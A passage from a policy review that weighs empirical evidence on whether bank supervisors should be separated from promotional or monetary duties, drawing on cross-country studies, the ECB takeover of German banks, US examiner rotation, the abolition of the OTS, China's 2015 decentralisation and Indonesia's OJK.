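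Under the French arrangement, the unit that helps a firm apply for a licence does not grant it, but Kirakul and colleagues point out that such a unit can still put pressure on the licensing staff. By the time the licensing staff receive an application, their co-workers in the unit have spent months helping the firm prepare it.

They suggest that the level at which the two reporting lines meet is what matters. If the supervisors and the promoters share a deputy, that deputy can settle a dispute without telling anyone else. If they have different deputies, the dispute has to go up to the head of the institution or its board. They think promotional duties call for more distance than oversight duties do, because the risk of conflict is greater. Here too, separation reduces the sharing of information, for example when a promoter wants to license a new kind of bank and needs a supervisor to say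 what could go wrong with it.

Yet wherever the reporting lines meet, someone is responsible for both duties. The Dutch central bank has one way around this, though it uses it for winding up banks and not for promotion. The executive director in charge of resolution does not have banking supervision as a primary responsibility. On most resolution matters, this director's vote carries as much weight as those of all the other executive directors combined and breaks ties, so the others cannot outvote the director. A combined body could give its head of supervision the same voting power over safety decisions, which would deal with the main weakness of internal separation without creating a second organisation.

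Dividing staff between promotion and supervision also does not reduce the extra supervisory work that successful promotion creates. Hong Kong granted eight licences for virtual banks between March and May 2019, and its banking supervision staff has since grown by over 10%. Australia's supervisor also hired more people when it introduced a restricted licence for new banks. If promotion attracts more firms but the supervisory budget stays the same, the authority will examine each firm less thoroughly.

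### Whether countries follow the standards

Supervisors describe themselves in questionnaires, so IMF and World Bank assessments should be better evidence. The Basel Committee's *Core Principles Methodology* (2006) recommends using two outside assessors with strong supervisory backgrounds. They need access to internal documents and meet bankers and auditors as well as officials. They grade each principle on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. The *Methodology* also states that a law's existence alone does not show that a country meets a criterion, and that the grades have "virtually no relevance" when supervisors assess themselves.

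Kirakul and colleagues report that assessors have repeatedly recommended clearer priorities among supervisors' duties. Where changing the law was not feasible, the IMF sometimes suggested a formal document stating that safety comes first. The World Economic Forum (2018), which published an IMF chart of 37 countries assessed between 2013 and 2017, reported that many supervisors lacked the independence, resources and legal protection they needed. *Good Supervision* (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023) found that unclear mandates and a lack of independence were still hindering supervision. It drew on 60 assessments made between 2012 and June 2023, according to Santoni, Rapalino and Nesti in *A comparative review of worldwide on-site banking supervision trends through the lens*.

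We cannot tell from these findings how many countries break the rule on competing duties. Assessors give one grade for the whole of Principle 1, and the rule is only one of its seven essential criteria in the current text. A country with a poor grade may have failed on something else, such as its power to revoke licences, and a country that breaks the rule may still be graded "largely compliant" if the assessors consider the breach minor. Assessments are also voluntary, so governments that expect bad results may be less likely to request them.

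In April 2021, the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, surveyed the national bodies responsible for banking supervision and related work. It sent questions to about 100 of them and received 82 substantial replies. The EBA (2021) concluded that most had good protection for their independence, but it did not check their answers or judge whether any particular authority was independent. Some of those that did not reply were ministries with supervisory tasks, which are among the bodies least likely to be independent of government, so the replies may give too favourable a picture.

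The EBA's four headings were operational, financial and personal independence, and accountability. It asked mainly about political independence, so its findings are of little use on competing duties. It attributed much of bank supervisors' practice to their close ties with central banks, whose independence EU law has long protected. Kirakul and colleagues, however, found that central banks had the broadest mandates. All 13 central banks in their survey reported at least nine objectives, counting safety itself, while some stand-alone supervisors had far fewer. The two surveys cover different sets of countries, but together they suggest that the supervisors best protected from ministers often have the most competing duties.

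Neither survey shows whether banks are safer where the supervisor has fewer duties or ranks them more clearly. A country may pass an excellent law after a banking crisis because its supervision was poor, or a cautious supervisor may keep banks sound under a statute that also requires it to promote them. To find out, researchers have to compare supervisory arrangements with bank outcomes, such as non-performing loans. *Strengthening Bank Regulation and Supervision* (Dordevic, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) took a step in this direction by examining how assessment grades relate to bank fragility.

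## Statistical comparisons across countries and agencies

Most statistical studies of bank supervisors compare those with more or less freedom from ministers, or compare central banks, which also control inflation, with agencies that only supervise. These studies bear on separation only indirectly, because they do not examine whether the supervisor must also promote its industry. A set of American programme ratings is more directly relevant because it covers regulators with and without other duties.

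### Freedom from ministers and bad loans

Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2025), in *Does Regulatory and Supervisory Independence Affect Financial Stability?*, scored the laws of 98 countries from 1999 to 2019 by how much freedom they gave bank supervisors from politicians. Their index has five items: who appoints the head of the agency, who can remove her, how long her term lasts, whether the agency needs government approval to issue binding rules, and whether it needs that approval to set its budget. On the first item, a country scores 0 if ministers appoint the head, 0.25 if parliament does, and 1 if independent bodies do so without any politicians. A term of three years or less scores 0 and a term of more than six years scores 1.

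They then compared these scores with the non-performing loans of about 2,500 banks in 69 countries. Politicians often want banks to lend freely before an election, so a supervisor who doesn't answer to them should find it easier to restrain risky lending. She may also find it easier to make banks write off bad loans, since they can't hold out for a more lenient minister.

The study relates a bank's bad loans in one year to its supervisor's independence the year before. Bad loans are hard to compare because countries define them differently and some banks always have more of them. The study therefore uses a hierarchical model, which gives each country and each bank its own baseline and treats banks in the same country as related. The model also controls for each bank's size, efficiency, liquidity and capital, and for national conditions such as growth and inflation.

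The main result, from Sowerbutts (2025), *Regulatory independence and financial stability*, is that a one-unit rise in the index is associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in non-performing loans. A bank with 5% of its loans non-performing would have 4.6% instead. If the index adds up its items, one unit is the difference between a supervisor that needs the government's approval for its budget and one that doesn't. The benefit is modest, but it would apply to every bank in the country.

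Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), an earlier working-paper version with the same title, reported a much larger figure. It examined reforms that increased independence rather than the level of the index. In its full model, which covered 39 countries and about 35,000 yearly observations of banks, bad loans were 2.8 percentage points lower in the year after a reform, with a standard error of 0.24. The two figures measure different things, so the later one does not correct the earlier one.

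The earlier estimate looks less secure than its small standard error suggests. The data contain only two or three reforms a year, somewhat more than 50 in all, and every bank in a country experiences the same reform and much the same economy. The timing is also odd if the reform worked by making banks lend more carefully, because most of the loans on a bank's books a year later were made before the reform. Write-offs could produce an effect that quickly, and so could a recovery from a crisis that had prompted the reform. The number of reforms peaked in 2003 and 2011, and according to the working paper, those of 2011 and 2012 were likely a reaction to the financial crisis.

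The working paper also found that banks lent less after a reform, although they became more efficient and no less profitable. Lower lending by itself would raise the share of bad loans, so it can't explain why that share fell. But it is a drawback for anyone whose job is to promote economic growth, and it fits the theoretical prediction that supervisors further removed from growth-minded politicians will be stricter. Whether they are too strict depends on how good the loans that banks didn't make would have been, which the study does not measure.

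### How far the independence result holds

The 2025 result holds up under several checks. More independence also goes with steadier bank profits and greater distance from insolvency, and the link holds for large and small banks, state-owned and private banks, and banks with and without political connections. It also holds when Fraccaroli and colleagues leave out American, Indonesian and Greek banks. They also used an instrumental variable, which affects independence but should affect bad loans only through independence. According to a World Bank blog post on the study, this rules out reverse causality and omitted factors. That claim is rather strong, because the method works only if the instrument doesn't affect bad loans in any other way, and the data can't fully prove this.

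In one check, however, Fraccaroli and colleagues replaced their index with three older indexes of supervisory independence, and the coefficients turned positive and were not statistically significant. They have reasons to prefer their own index, since one of the older ones includes whether courts can hold supervisors liable, which has little to do with politicians, and another does not change over time. Even so, the finding depends on which parts of independence are counted, so the evidence does not support a claim as broad as "independent supervisors have sounder banks."

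All five items also describe the law rather than practice, and the 2020 working paper gives examples of how widely the two can differ. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, scores rather low because it operates under the finance ministry, yet the IMF found no evidence that the ministry influenced its supervisory decisions. Australia's parliament can reject the supervisor's standards but had never done so. Turkey's supervisor had strong legal independence, but the IMF saw several ways for the government to influence it. If these gaps between law and practice were random, they would probably make a real effect look smaller than it is. They may not be random, because a government that intends to ignore the law loses little by passing a good one.

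The evidence is weakest on crises, the outcome supervisors most want to avoid. Sowerbutts explains that systemic crises were too rare for the study to test whether independence prevents them. During crashes in bank shares, non-performing loans rose less where supervisors were more independent, but the link was no longer significant with a different list of crises. Non-performing loans mostly record ordinary losses, so a supervisor could do well on this measure for years and still miss the danger of a systemic crisis.

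Independence was associated with a larger fall in bad loans where the central bank was the supervisor, perhaps because central banks know more about the health of the financial sector. Sowerbutts notes that the fall could instead have been smaller if combining the jobs had divided the supervisor's attention. Independence helped less where supervisors had very extensive powers, and according to the World Bank post it "can even backfire". The post's suggested explanation is that banks may capture a powerful supervisor who is independent of government. This is plausible, but the study did not observe it directly.

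According to a closing slide from a talk on the study, independence helps less when supervisors have "too many responsibilities". The underlying result concerns the extent of supervisors' *powers*, not the number of their duties, so it is much less relevant to competing mandates than this wording suggests. The slide also lists central bank supervision as weakening the benefit, although the talk's own results and both later summaries report the opposite. The slide is probably just carelessly worded.

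None of the five items concerns what the supervisor is supposed to achieve, so a supervisor could get the top score on all of them even if its statute required it to help the country's banks grow. The study is therefore evidence about political independence. It gives a government creating a new supervisor some reason to protect the supervisor's head and budget from ministers, but it does not show that removing a promotional mandate would have a similar effect.

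If anything, the central-bank result slightly weakens the case against competing duties. Kirakul and colleagues found that central banks had the broadest mandates of any supervisors, yet independence seems to be most valuable there. But central banks differ from other supervisors in many ways, including the information they have, their pay and their prestige, and any of these could outweigh harm from their extra duties.

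### When the supervisor also controls inflation

A central bank that also supervises banks has two jobs that can conflict. When it raises interest rates to control inflation, some borrowers struggle to repay their loans, and the central bank may be tempted to supervise their lenders more leniently. Researchers can therefore use central banks to study whether a second duty distorts supervision, although controlling inflation is not a promotional duty.

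*Bank Safety and Soundness and the Structure of Bank Supervision* (Barth, Dopico and colleagues, 2002) describes a study by Ioannidou of the formal actions that American supervisors took against banks. She found that the Federal Reserve, which shares supervision with other federal agencies, supervised banks somewhat more leniently when it raised its main interest rate. Barth and colleagues suggest that the Federal Reserve may have been compensating banks for the extra pressure of higher rates. Ioannidou's study covers one country, but it has an advantage over most of the others here because it examines what a supervisor did and not only how its banks performed.

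Barth and colleagues made a broader comparison, with data for 70 countries, mostly from 1999. They left out offshore financial centres, whose banks mainly serve foreigners, and ran the analysis first without the 12 formerly planned economies and then with them. The central bank supervised banks, alone or with another agency, in 37 of the 58 countries outside that group. The table gives some of their estimates for non-performing loans, in percentage points of all loans, with t-statistics in brackets. If there were no true difference, a t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction would occur less than one time in 20.

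| Difference between countries | 54 countries without formerly planned economies | 65 countries with them |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank supervises banks | +4.27 (2.08) | +3.56 (1.89) |
| Supervisor one step more independent, on a three-step scale | −1.48 (−1.42) | −1.95 (−1.74) |
| Supervisor has one more legal power, out of 16 | +0.77 (2.03) | +0.67 (1.71) |
| Country scores one point better on a ten-point corruption index | −2.03 (−2.90) | −1.78 (−2.66) |

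The first row seems to support narrow mandates, and Barth and colleagues suggest that a more narrowly focused supervisor might monitor banks better. But the estimate is very imprecise. With a t-statistic of 2.08, the plausible range for the effect of central-bank supervision runs from almost zero to more than eight percentage points. Adding the 12 formerly planned economies helps less than the larger sample suggests, because the central bank was a supervisor in all of them, so they add no cases where it was not.

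The study's data on bad loans also cover only one year, so it can't compare a country before and after it changed its supervisor. Poorer countries were more likely to have their central banks supervise commercial banks, and trouble at banks may lead governments to change who supervises them. Barth and colleagues adjusted for national income, and when a test suggested that bad loans and the choice of supervisor might influence each other, they used a two-stage method to separate the two effects. How well that method works depends on its instruments, as in the independence study.

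The row on legal powers shows why the table's associations may not be causal. Going by that row, a supervisor with four more powers than another would oversee banks with about three percentage points more bad loans. It is hard to believe that one of the 16 powers, the power to make a bank reorganise itself, damages the bank's loans. Perhaps governments grant more powers when their banks are already weak, or perhaps powerful supervisors abuse their position. Beck and colleagues later gave the second explanation some support in a study of firms in 37 countries, which found that stronger supervisors generally went with more corruption in lending, but not in countries with highly developed institutions.

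The way countries are classified can change the result. Barth and colleagues report on a related study of profits at more than 2,300 banks. When the study relied on supervisors' own descriptions of who supervised banks, neither the number of supervisors nor the role of the central bank had a significant effect on profits. For eight countries, those descriptions differed from the ones in a reference book, and once the study accounted for these differences, countries with a single supervisor had significantly lower bank profits. A single cross-country estimate that is only just significant therefore deserves little weight.

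A more basic problem is that a strict supervisor may make banks look worse. Banks can hide a bad loan by lending the borrower more money, and a good supervisor will make them report it. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that independence could therefore raise measured bad loans in a downturn, even if it prevented some of them during the boom. The same applies to central-bank supervision. Reported bad loans that are four points higher could reflect either careless lending or honest accounting.

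### Why the studies disagree

Other studies, from before and after Barth and colleagues' work, had mixed results, which Fraccaroli reviews in *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans*. Dincer and Eichengreen (2013) also found more bad loans where the central bank supervised, but the difference disappeared when they accounted for the supervisor's independence. Koetter and colleagues (2014) found no effect on bad loans, and Hasan and Mester (2008) found no significant link with problem loans. Goodhart and Schoenmaker (1995) found fewer bank failures under central banks, but warned that this might reflect inefficient supervision. A supervisor can keep failures down by propping up banks that ought to close.

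Dincer and Eichengreen's result is the most informative, because it suggests that Barth and colleagues may have mistaken a lack of independence for a conflict of duties. Goodhart and Schoenmaker had noticed that the more independent central banks were less likely to supervise banks. So even if central banks are generally more independent than other supervisors, as people usually think, the ones that supervised may have been mostly the less independent ones. In that case, the banks they supervised could have had more bad loans because of political pressure, even if the second duty did no harm.

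Fraccaroli and colleagues point out that where the central bank was the supervisor, Dincer and Eichengreen used an index that mostly measures its independence in setting interest rates. A central bank may be free to set interest rates even though ministers have a large say in how it treats a failing bank. In the 2025 study, a standard index of central-bank independence had no significant relationship with bad loans, but the new index of supervisory independence did.

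Fraccaroli's paper compares supervision by the central bank alone, by a separate agency alone, and by both. His data cover 116 countries from 1970 to 2016. In 2016, the central bank was the only supervisor in 66% of the countries, a separate agency was the only supervisor in 21%, and the two shared supervision in 13%. He classified countries by who controlled the information as well as by formal structure. For example, he counts France as having central-bank supervision because the governor of the central bank chairs the separate supervisory authority.

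His first results partly agreed with those of Barth and colleagues. Bad loans were higher where the central bank supervised alone, lower under shared supervision, and not significantly related to supervision by an agency alone. After he added year effects, which remove changes that affect all countries at once, the central-bank result was no longer significant and the shared-supervision result was only weakly significant. He concludes that the choice of supervisor may have no effect on bad loans by itself.

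If several countries take supervision away from their central banks while bad loans are falling worldwide, comparing only the years before and after will make the reform seem to have reduced bad loans. Year effects compare these countries with others in the same year, so the model attributes to the reform only any fall beyond that in the other countries. Fraccaroli's model also has country effects, which compare each country with itself at other times. These remove lasting differences in wealth, law and accounting that could have distorted the results of Barth and colleagues, whose single year of data allowed neither correction.

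Once a model includes country effects, it can estimate what a change in arrangement did only from countries that made one, and most countries rarely do. A real but moderate effect could therefore go undetected. The disappearance of the central-bank result is good reason to doubt the four-point estimate from 1999, but it does not prove that a second duty is harmless.

In *The architecture of supervision*, Ampudia, Beck and colleagues (2019) similarly find no sign in a large international sample that countries that combine monetary policy with supervision have less stable prices or financial systems, although they call this evidence tentative. The finding calls for some caution because the European Central Bank, which performs both functions itself, published the paper. But Fraccaroli's results with year effects support the same conclusion.

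They also explain that combining the two jobs could help, because a central bank and a separate supervisor can work against each other if each ignores how its decisions affect the other. In one economic model they cite, this causes a welfare loss of 6%, while the losses in other models are smaller. The advantage depends on the combined institution keeping enough tools and staff for both jobs. If a government asks a central bank to supervise without giving it new instruments or trained people, both jobs may suffer.

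The European Central Bank handles both supervision and monetary policy but keeps their objectives, tasks and decision-making separate. Ampudia and colleagues think the two functions could share more information without breaching that separation.

Central banks that also supervise banks are only a partial analogy for agencies that promote the industry they supervise. Controlling inflation and keeping banks sound conflict at times, but over the long run each tends to make the other easier. A central bank is also seldom judged on how fast banks grow, while a promoter is judged on its industry's growth. If combining two fairly compatible duties does no detectable harm to banks, we learn rather little about combining supervision with a duty to make the supervised companies succeed.

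### Whether two supervisors are harder to capture

The clearest positive result in Fraccaroli's paper is that banks in countries with a high risk of capture had significantly fewer bad loans under shared supervision, even after he controlled for country and year effects. Sharing supervision made little difference where the risk was low. Laffont and Martimort's theory of collusion predicts this pattern.

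Fraccaroli (2020) measures capture indirectly, using an international index of how well countries control corruption. The index is based on perceptions and covers everything from petty bribes to the influence of business elites on the state. A country can have honest bank supervisors and corrupt customs officers, or the reverse. Shared supervision was also uncommon, at 13% of the sample in 2016, so the finding must rest on a small number of countries that combined shared supervision with a high risk of capture. Fraccaroli observes that researchers had paid much less attention to shared supervision than to the choice between a central bank and an agency, so there is little other work to check the finding against.

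Barth and colleagues found that, in their main sample, banks in countries with several supervisors had less capital, by more than two percentage points of assets, and so a thinner cushion against losses. They attribute this to "competition in laxity", in which supervisors become lenient to attract or keep banks. American banks, for instance, can change their supervisor by switching between state and national charters.

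Both results could be right. Two supervisors who inspect the same bank can catch each other's mistakes, but if each bank can choose its supervisor, both have a reason to be lenient. How supervision is arranged probably matters more than the number of agencies. The finding gives little support to structural separation, because separation usually leaves firms with a single supervisor.

### Ratings of American agencies

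The American ratings are more relevant because the agencies rated have different duties. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office graded about 1,000 federal programmes with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. The questionnaire covered each programme's purpose, planning, management and results, and produced a score from 0 to 100, with results counting for half. The regulatory programmes spanned many industries, so the ratings put very different regulators on one scale.

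Carrigan's finding that regulators with non-regulatory duties do worse on average comes from these ratings. He and Poole link it to confusion among staff, but it could also arise because staff neglect the duty that is harder to measure, as the multitask model predicts. The average gap between agencies can't distinguish these explanations, because either would produce it, but looking at each agency's programmes separately could in principle. If staff put their effort into promotion, the promotional programmes should do well while the regulatory ones suffer, whereas confusion about priorities should harm both. The difference matters for the remedy, since ranking the duties mainly helps with confusion.

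"Non-regulatory duties" is a much wider category than promotion. An agency that regulates may also run a public service, hand out grants, manage land or collect revenue, and most of these duties give it no reason to want companies to succeed. If only the agencies that promote an industry did badly, the average for the whole group would understate how badly they did. But agencies with any additional duty might do badly because their managers are overstretched, in which case removing a promotional duty would help no more than removing any other duty of the same size.

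The ratings may exaggerate the gap. The questionnaire gave higher scores to programmes with clear goals and measurable targets, which are harder to write down for an agency with several conflicting duties. Such an agency could lose points even if it supervised just as well as one with fewer duties. The budget office also worked for the president, so its staff may have been more lenient with programmes the administration liked, but this would distort the comparison only if they treated agencies with several duties differently on average.

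High scores do not necessarily mean that people were safer, either. Results usually meant progress towards a programme's own targets, and a regulator can meet a target for inspections without finding the flaw that causes the next accident. Serious accidents are rare, so a weak regulator may have none during a six-year rating period, and a good one may have one by chance. Carrigan also examined the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf oil spill, a case that allows a closer look at whether the agency's other duties contributed to the failure.

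Finally, Congress does not assign duties at random. It may give one agency several duties because the industry is complicated or the work overlaps, and either would make the agency's job harder under any arrangement. Splitting such an agency could leave two bodies that have to coordinate constantly and perform no better than the original. A difference in performance between agencies therefore cannot show how one of them would perform if Congress took a duty away.

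## Studies of supervisory powers that were moved

When a government moves supervision from one body to another, researchers can compare the same firms under both supervisors, which avoids many of the problems of comparing countries. But transfers, like the independence reforms, often follow a crisis, when banks would have changed anyway. The new supervisor may also have better staff or a bigger budget, which makes it hard to know how much of any improvement came from removing a competing duty.

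Researchers usually handle the first problem with *difference-in-differences*. They find a similar group of firms that kept their old supervisor and subtract that group's change from the change in the group that moved.

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over the supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014, while national authorities kept supervising the smaller ones. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compared risk weights at 29 German banks that moved to the ECB with those at 14 that stayed under national supervision. Risk weights determine how much of its own capital a bank must hold against a loan. On average, they rose by 5.7% at the banks that moved and fell by 1.2% at those that stayed. If the banks that moved would otherwise have had the same 1.2% fall, the transfer raised their risk weights by 6.9%.

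Nobody can observe what would have happened without the transfer. The banks that moved to ECB supervision had average assets of €205 billion, against €24 billion for those that stayed, so anything else that affected only large banks after 2014 could be mistaken for an effect of the transfer.

### What the ECB changed at German banks

Haselmann and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing loans to the same company. Many German companies borrowed both from a bank whose supervision had moved and from one whose supervision had not. If such a company got into trouble, its loans became riskier for both lenders, so a difference between the lenders' risk weights must have another cause. The banks calculated these weights with their own models, but supervisors had to approve the models and could demand more cautious ones.

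In this comparison, risk weights rose by 7.1 percentage points more at the banks that moved to ECB supervision. Loan losses did not diverge between the two groups, which suggests the ECB was demanding more capital for the same risk. To check whether bank size explained the rise, the study also split the banks below the ECB's €30 billion threshold at €15 billion. The larger banks in that group showed no similar rise.

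The national supervisors seem to have been lenient mainly towards large banks. Before the transfer, large banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than small ones for the same company, although their losses were 0.6 points higher. Afterwards the gap disappeared. Banks with heavy losses had received no better treatment than healthy ones, so Haselmann and colleagues doubt that the supervisors were protecting the local economy. They think large banks had more influence because these banks could spend more on lobbying and offer supervisors better jobs.

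That is an inference from who benefited. A wish to have strong national banks would also have favoured the largest ones, and the data can't easily separate the two motives. The transfer is evidence about distance from the banks more than about competing duties, because the body that lost supervision had no statutory duty to promote banks and the institution that gained it also sets interest rates.

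The greater distance may have left the ECB less informed about its banks. Haselmann and colleagues scored how well banks' models ranked borrowers by their chance of default, with 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one no better than chance. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at the banks that stayed under national supervisors, but fell from 0.63 to 0.61 at the larger banks that moved to the ECB. They conclude that the ECB knew less about its banks than the national supervisors did. The evidence is indirect because the scores measure the banks' models, not the supervisors' knowledge. The models got worse at ranking the safer borrowers, which could also happen if a cautious supervisor refused to accept very low estimates of risk.

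In terms of the earlier example, the new supervisor seems to have acted on more of the problems it found, but may have found fewer problems.

A government could try to avoid this loss by moving the old supervisor's staff too. The ECB partly did this by including national officials in the joint team that supervised each bank. It was also short of staff, and four months after it started it asked for 117 more posts. Meanwhile, national officials made up most of the teams for the smaller banks that had moved to ECB supervision. When Haselmann and colleagues left those banks out, the rise in risk weights was 8.4 points instead of 7.1. They also report that models distinguished better between borrowers where the whole team was national. National officials may therefore have kept some of the old leniency as well as their local knowledge.

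Both groups of banks faced the same capital rules, which helps the comparison. But the ECB had also reviewed the banks' assets before taking over, and it brought in supervisors from other countries. The main result holds when the study excludes the review period, though it still reflects the combined effect of all the changes, including new leadership and a strong wish after the crisis to look tough.

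Stricter supervision also had economic drawbacks. The banks that moved to ECB supervision cut their lending to a given company by about 10% relative to the others, and some of the riskier lending shifted to banks that national authorities still supervised. Companies that had relied on the large banks had lower sales and employment. An official responsible for growth would have had good reason to object. But *Centralised or decentralised banking supervision*, a study of 746 European banks from 2011 to 2018, found that banks under the ECB reduced their credit risk compared with those under national supervisors.

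### American banks with two supervisors in turn

Under a 1994 US law, state and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two treat the same bank. Because the timetable doesn't depend on the bank's condition, federal examiners are no more likely than state ones to arrive in a bad year for the bank.

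Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). An early version of the study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state banks with assets below $10 billion, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then reversed some of the downgrades. The difference was largest in the management rating, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

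Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital and lower profits after federal examinations. As Barth and colleagues had warned, the stricter supervisor made the banks look worse. Other outcomes suggest that the state examiners' leniency did harm. States whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government aid from the financial crisis. Banks were also more likely to fail later if their state and federal ratings had differed more.

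The state examiners would have little reason to undo the federal downgrades if the rotation were simply a division of labour, with a quick check by the state followed by a thorough one by the federal agency. State leniency also increased when the local economy was weak, which is when thorough examinations are most useful.

The explanation for the leniency changed between versions of the study. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) thought regulatory capture accounted for some of the differences between states. The 2013 manuscript finds no support for corruption or the hope of later jobs at banks as explanations. It points instead to the states' smaller resources and their concern for the local economy. Local unemployment had the largest effect of the factors considered.

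Of the findings in these bank studies, the unemployment result comes closest to showing the effect of a promotional mandate. A state official who goes easy on a bank because the town needs its loans behaves much like one whose statute tells him to support growth. The result is therefore useful evidence that concern for growth can weaken supervision. It also suggests that deleting a promotional duty from a statute might not change much if the official still answers to people who care about local jobs. Part of the gap also came from a lack of money and skilled staff, which separation would not provide.

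Before the law that introduced the rotation, state and federal supervisors both oversaw a bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues find that supervision became more lenient once the supervisors took turns. Fraccaroli's result in favour of shared supervision therefore probably depends on both supervisors being present, because a lenient supervisor can undo a strict one's work when they alternate.

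### The end of the US thrift supervisor

The US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings and loan institutions, known as thrifts, which mainly made home loans. Fees from thrifts provided most of its funding, and a lender could sometimes change its supervisor by changing its charter. The OTS therefore had a financial reason to please the thrifts it was supposed to keep safe.

The largest of them, Washington Mutual, had $300 billion in assets when it failed in 2008. Agarwal and colleagues report that a congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delayed corrective action, which it traced to inconsistent oversight by the OTS and the federal deposit insurer. In 2010 Congress voted to abolish the OTS. The statute in Counsel Stack's *Powers and duties transferred* divided the agency's powers among three existing agencies, giving the Federal Reserve those over thrifts'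 parent companies.

In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2017) compared institutions formerly supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) with banks that already had other supervisors. They found that the former OTS institutions came under stricter supervision, yet increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%. The increase was concentrated in those with plenty of capital. One explanation is that the new supervisors forced managers to fix poor lending practices, which left sound institutions better able to lend.

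This differs from the German result, where stricter supervision went with less lending. Both results could hold, because the ECB raised the capital cost of particular loans, and improving a bank's management may have quite a different effect. But the American transfer happened while mortgage lending was recovering from a collapse, which gave thrifts more reason than other banks to look for new business. Comparing thrifts with other banks can't remove an influence that was much stronger on thrifts. Granja and Leuz conclude that a shift away from mortgages doesn't explain the whole increase in lending.

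Congress removed the agency's dependence on keeping the supervised firms as customers. That dependence is closer to a promotional interest than anything the ECB transfer removed, but Congress also abolished the agency's leadership and culture. A supervisor that kept its fee income and got a better director might also have become stricter.

### When China gave local offices the decisions

China's 2015 reform moved authority towards the local level, the opposite direction from Europe's. Before then, local offices of the national banking regulator gathered most of the information about bank branches, but the head office in Beijing usually made the final decision on penalties. In January 2015 the regulator gave its local offices full authority over the branches of local banks but kept the old system for the branches of national banks.

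In *Subordinates in Charge*, Dessein, Gong and colleagues (2025) compared local and national banks using data on 5,429 branches and about 12,000 penalties from 2010 to 2020. A branch's chance of receiving at least one penalty in a year rose by 6.3 to 8.8 percentage points more at local banks than at national ones, a difference equal to 57–80% of the average chance. An August 2026 version of the paper gives the same range.

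The increase is surprising if one expects local officials to be lenient, but Dessein and colleagues explain it with a model in which leniency leads them to hide information from Beijing. Suppose a case of misconduct has a severity of 0.5 on a scale up to 1. Beijing would like a fine equal to the severity, while the local office always prefers a fine 0.2 lower, in this case 0.3. Beijing knows that the office has a reason to understate severity, so it can't trust an exact figure. The office can credibly report only whether a case is serious, and Beijing then imposes a fine of 0.8, the average severity of the cases that the office reports as serious.

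The local office reports only cases with a severity above 0.6, because in milder cases it thinks that no fine would be a smaller mistake than a fine of 0.8. If the office can set the fine itself, it punishes every case above 0.2, and the average fine falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Beijing gets lower fines than it would like, but many more cases of misconduct lead to a fine. These figures come from the paper's formulas and differ slightly from those in its worked example.

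The model therefore predicts more penalties, smaller ones on average, and more variation in their size, and all three happened. If the banks had simply become riskier, or the local offices stricter, the average fine should have risen. The number of penalties also increased more in places far from Beijing and where economic conditions were hard to predict, which fits the idea that the old system had been losing local information.

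Changed incentives seem to have mattered less. In *Decentralizing Supervision*, a summary of an earlier version, Gong, Lambert and Wagner report that local offices were biased. For example, they were more lenient towards a branch if its bank did most of its business elsewhere, perhaps because other places would bear the damage from a failure. But the estimated effect of these biases was smaller than the gain from better use of information.

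That balance depends on how biased the local supervisor is. In the model, a strongly biased office punishes less often once it has the power to decide. The Chinese offices remained part of one hierarchy, and Beijing still appointed their heads and set their objectives, which probably limited their bias. American state supervisors don't answer to the federal agencies in this way, which may be why local control looks better in China than in the United States.

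Other changes are less of a worry because the regulator's 2018 merger with the insurance regulator affected both groups of branches, and the results hold after Dessein and colleagues allow for new hiring at local offices. The study is still limited because penalties record only the misconduct that officials chose to punish. Nobody knows how much they missed before or after the reform, so better detection is an inference from the pattern of fines.

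*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) also suggests that it helps for supervisors to be near the banks they oversee. It found that after an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby. The regulator's duties stayed the same, so distance alone caused these changes.

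The Chinese model implies that a new supervisory body may be poorly informed if the promotional body remains the industry's main contact. The promoter may report an obvious danger but keep quiet about an uncertain one because it expects the supervisor to overreact. A legal duty to share information would not fully solve this, since the promoter would still decide how to describe what it knew. The new supervisor would need its own access to firms.

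### Indonesia and British professional bodies

Indonesia moved bank supervision from its central bank, Bank Indonesia, to a new Financial Services Authority, the OJK, at the start of 2014. This separated supervision from a competing duty, monetary policy. The main reason for the move was that large financial companies had come to operate in several sectors at once, according to The Jakarta Post's *Realigning bank oversight* (2020). The OJK therefore also had to oversee insurers, pension funds and the stock market. Since all banks moved together, no Indonesian banks remained under the old supervisor for comparison.

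By 2020 the government wanted to move bank supervision from the OJK back to Bank Indonesia. Failures at insurers and finance companies had reportedly cost investors more than $3.5 billion, and the state's auditors had warned of inadequate supervision at eight banks. In an editorial, the Jakarta Post accepted that the OJK had performed poorly but opposed the move. It partly blamed the law that had set up the OJK in separate silos, and argued that Bank Indonesia would need a long time to build a new team of examiners. It also asked how supervisors could work properly during a pandemic while their agency was under threat.

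The same bill would have given Bank Indonesia a larger role in economic growth. Returning supervision to the bank would therefore have combined it with a mandate much closer to promotion than the one the bank had before 2014. A 2023 financial-sector law instead left bank supervision with the OJK and widened the OJK's responsibilities.

The poor record after 2014 shows that a government can remove a competing duty and still get weak supervision. It also suggests that a new supervisor will be vulnerable in its early years, when critics can use any failure to argue for undoing the reform. It does not show that separation failed, because the worst losses were outside banking and the OJK had taken on several industries at once.

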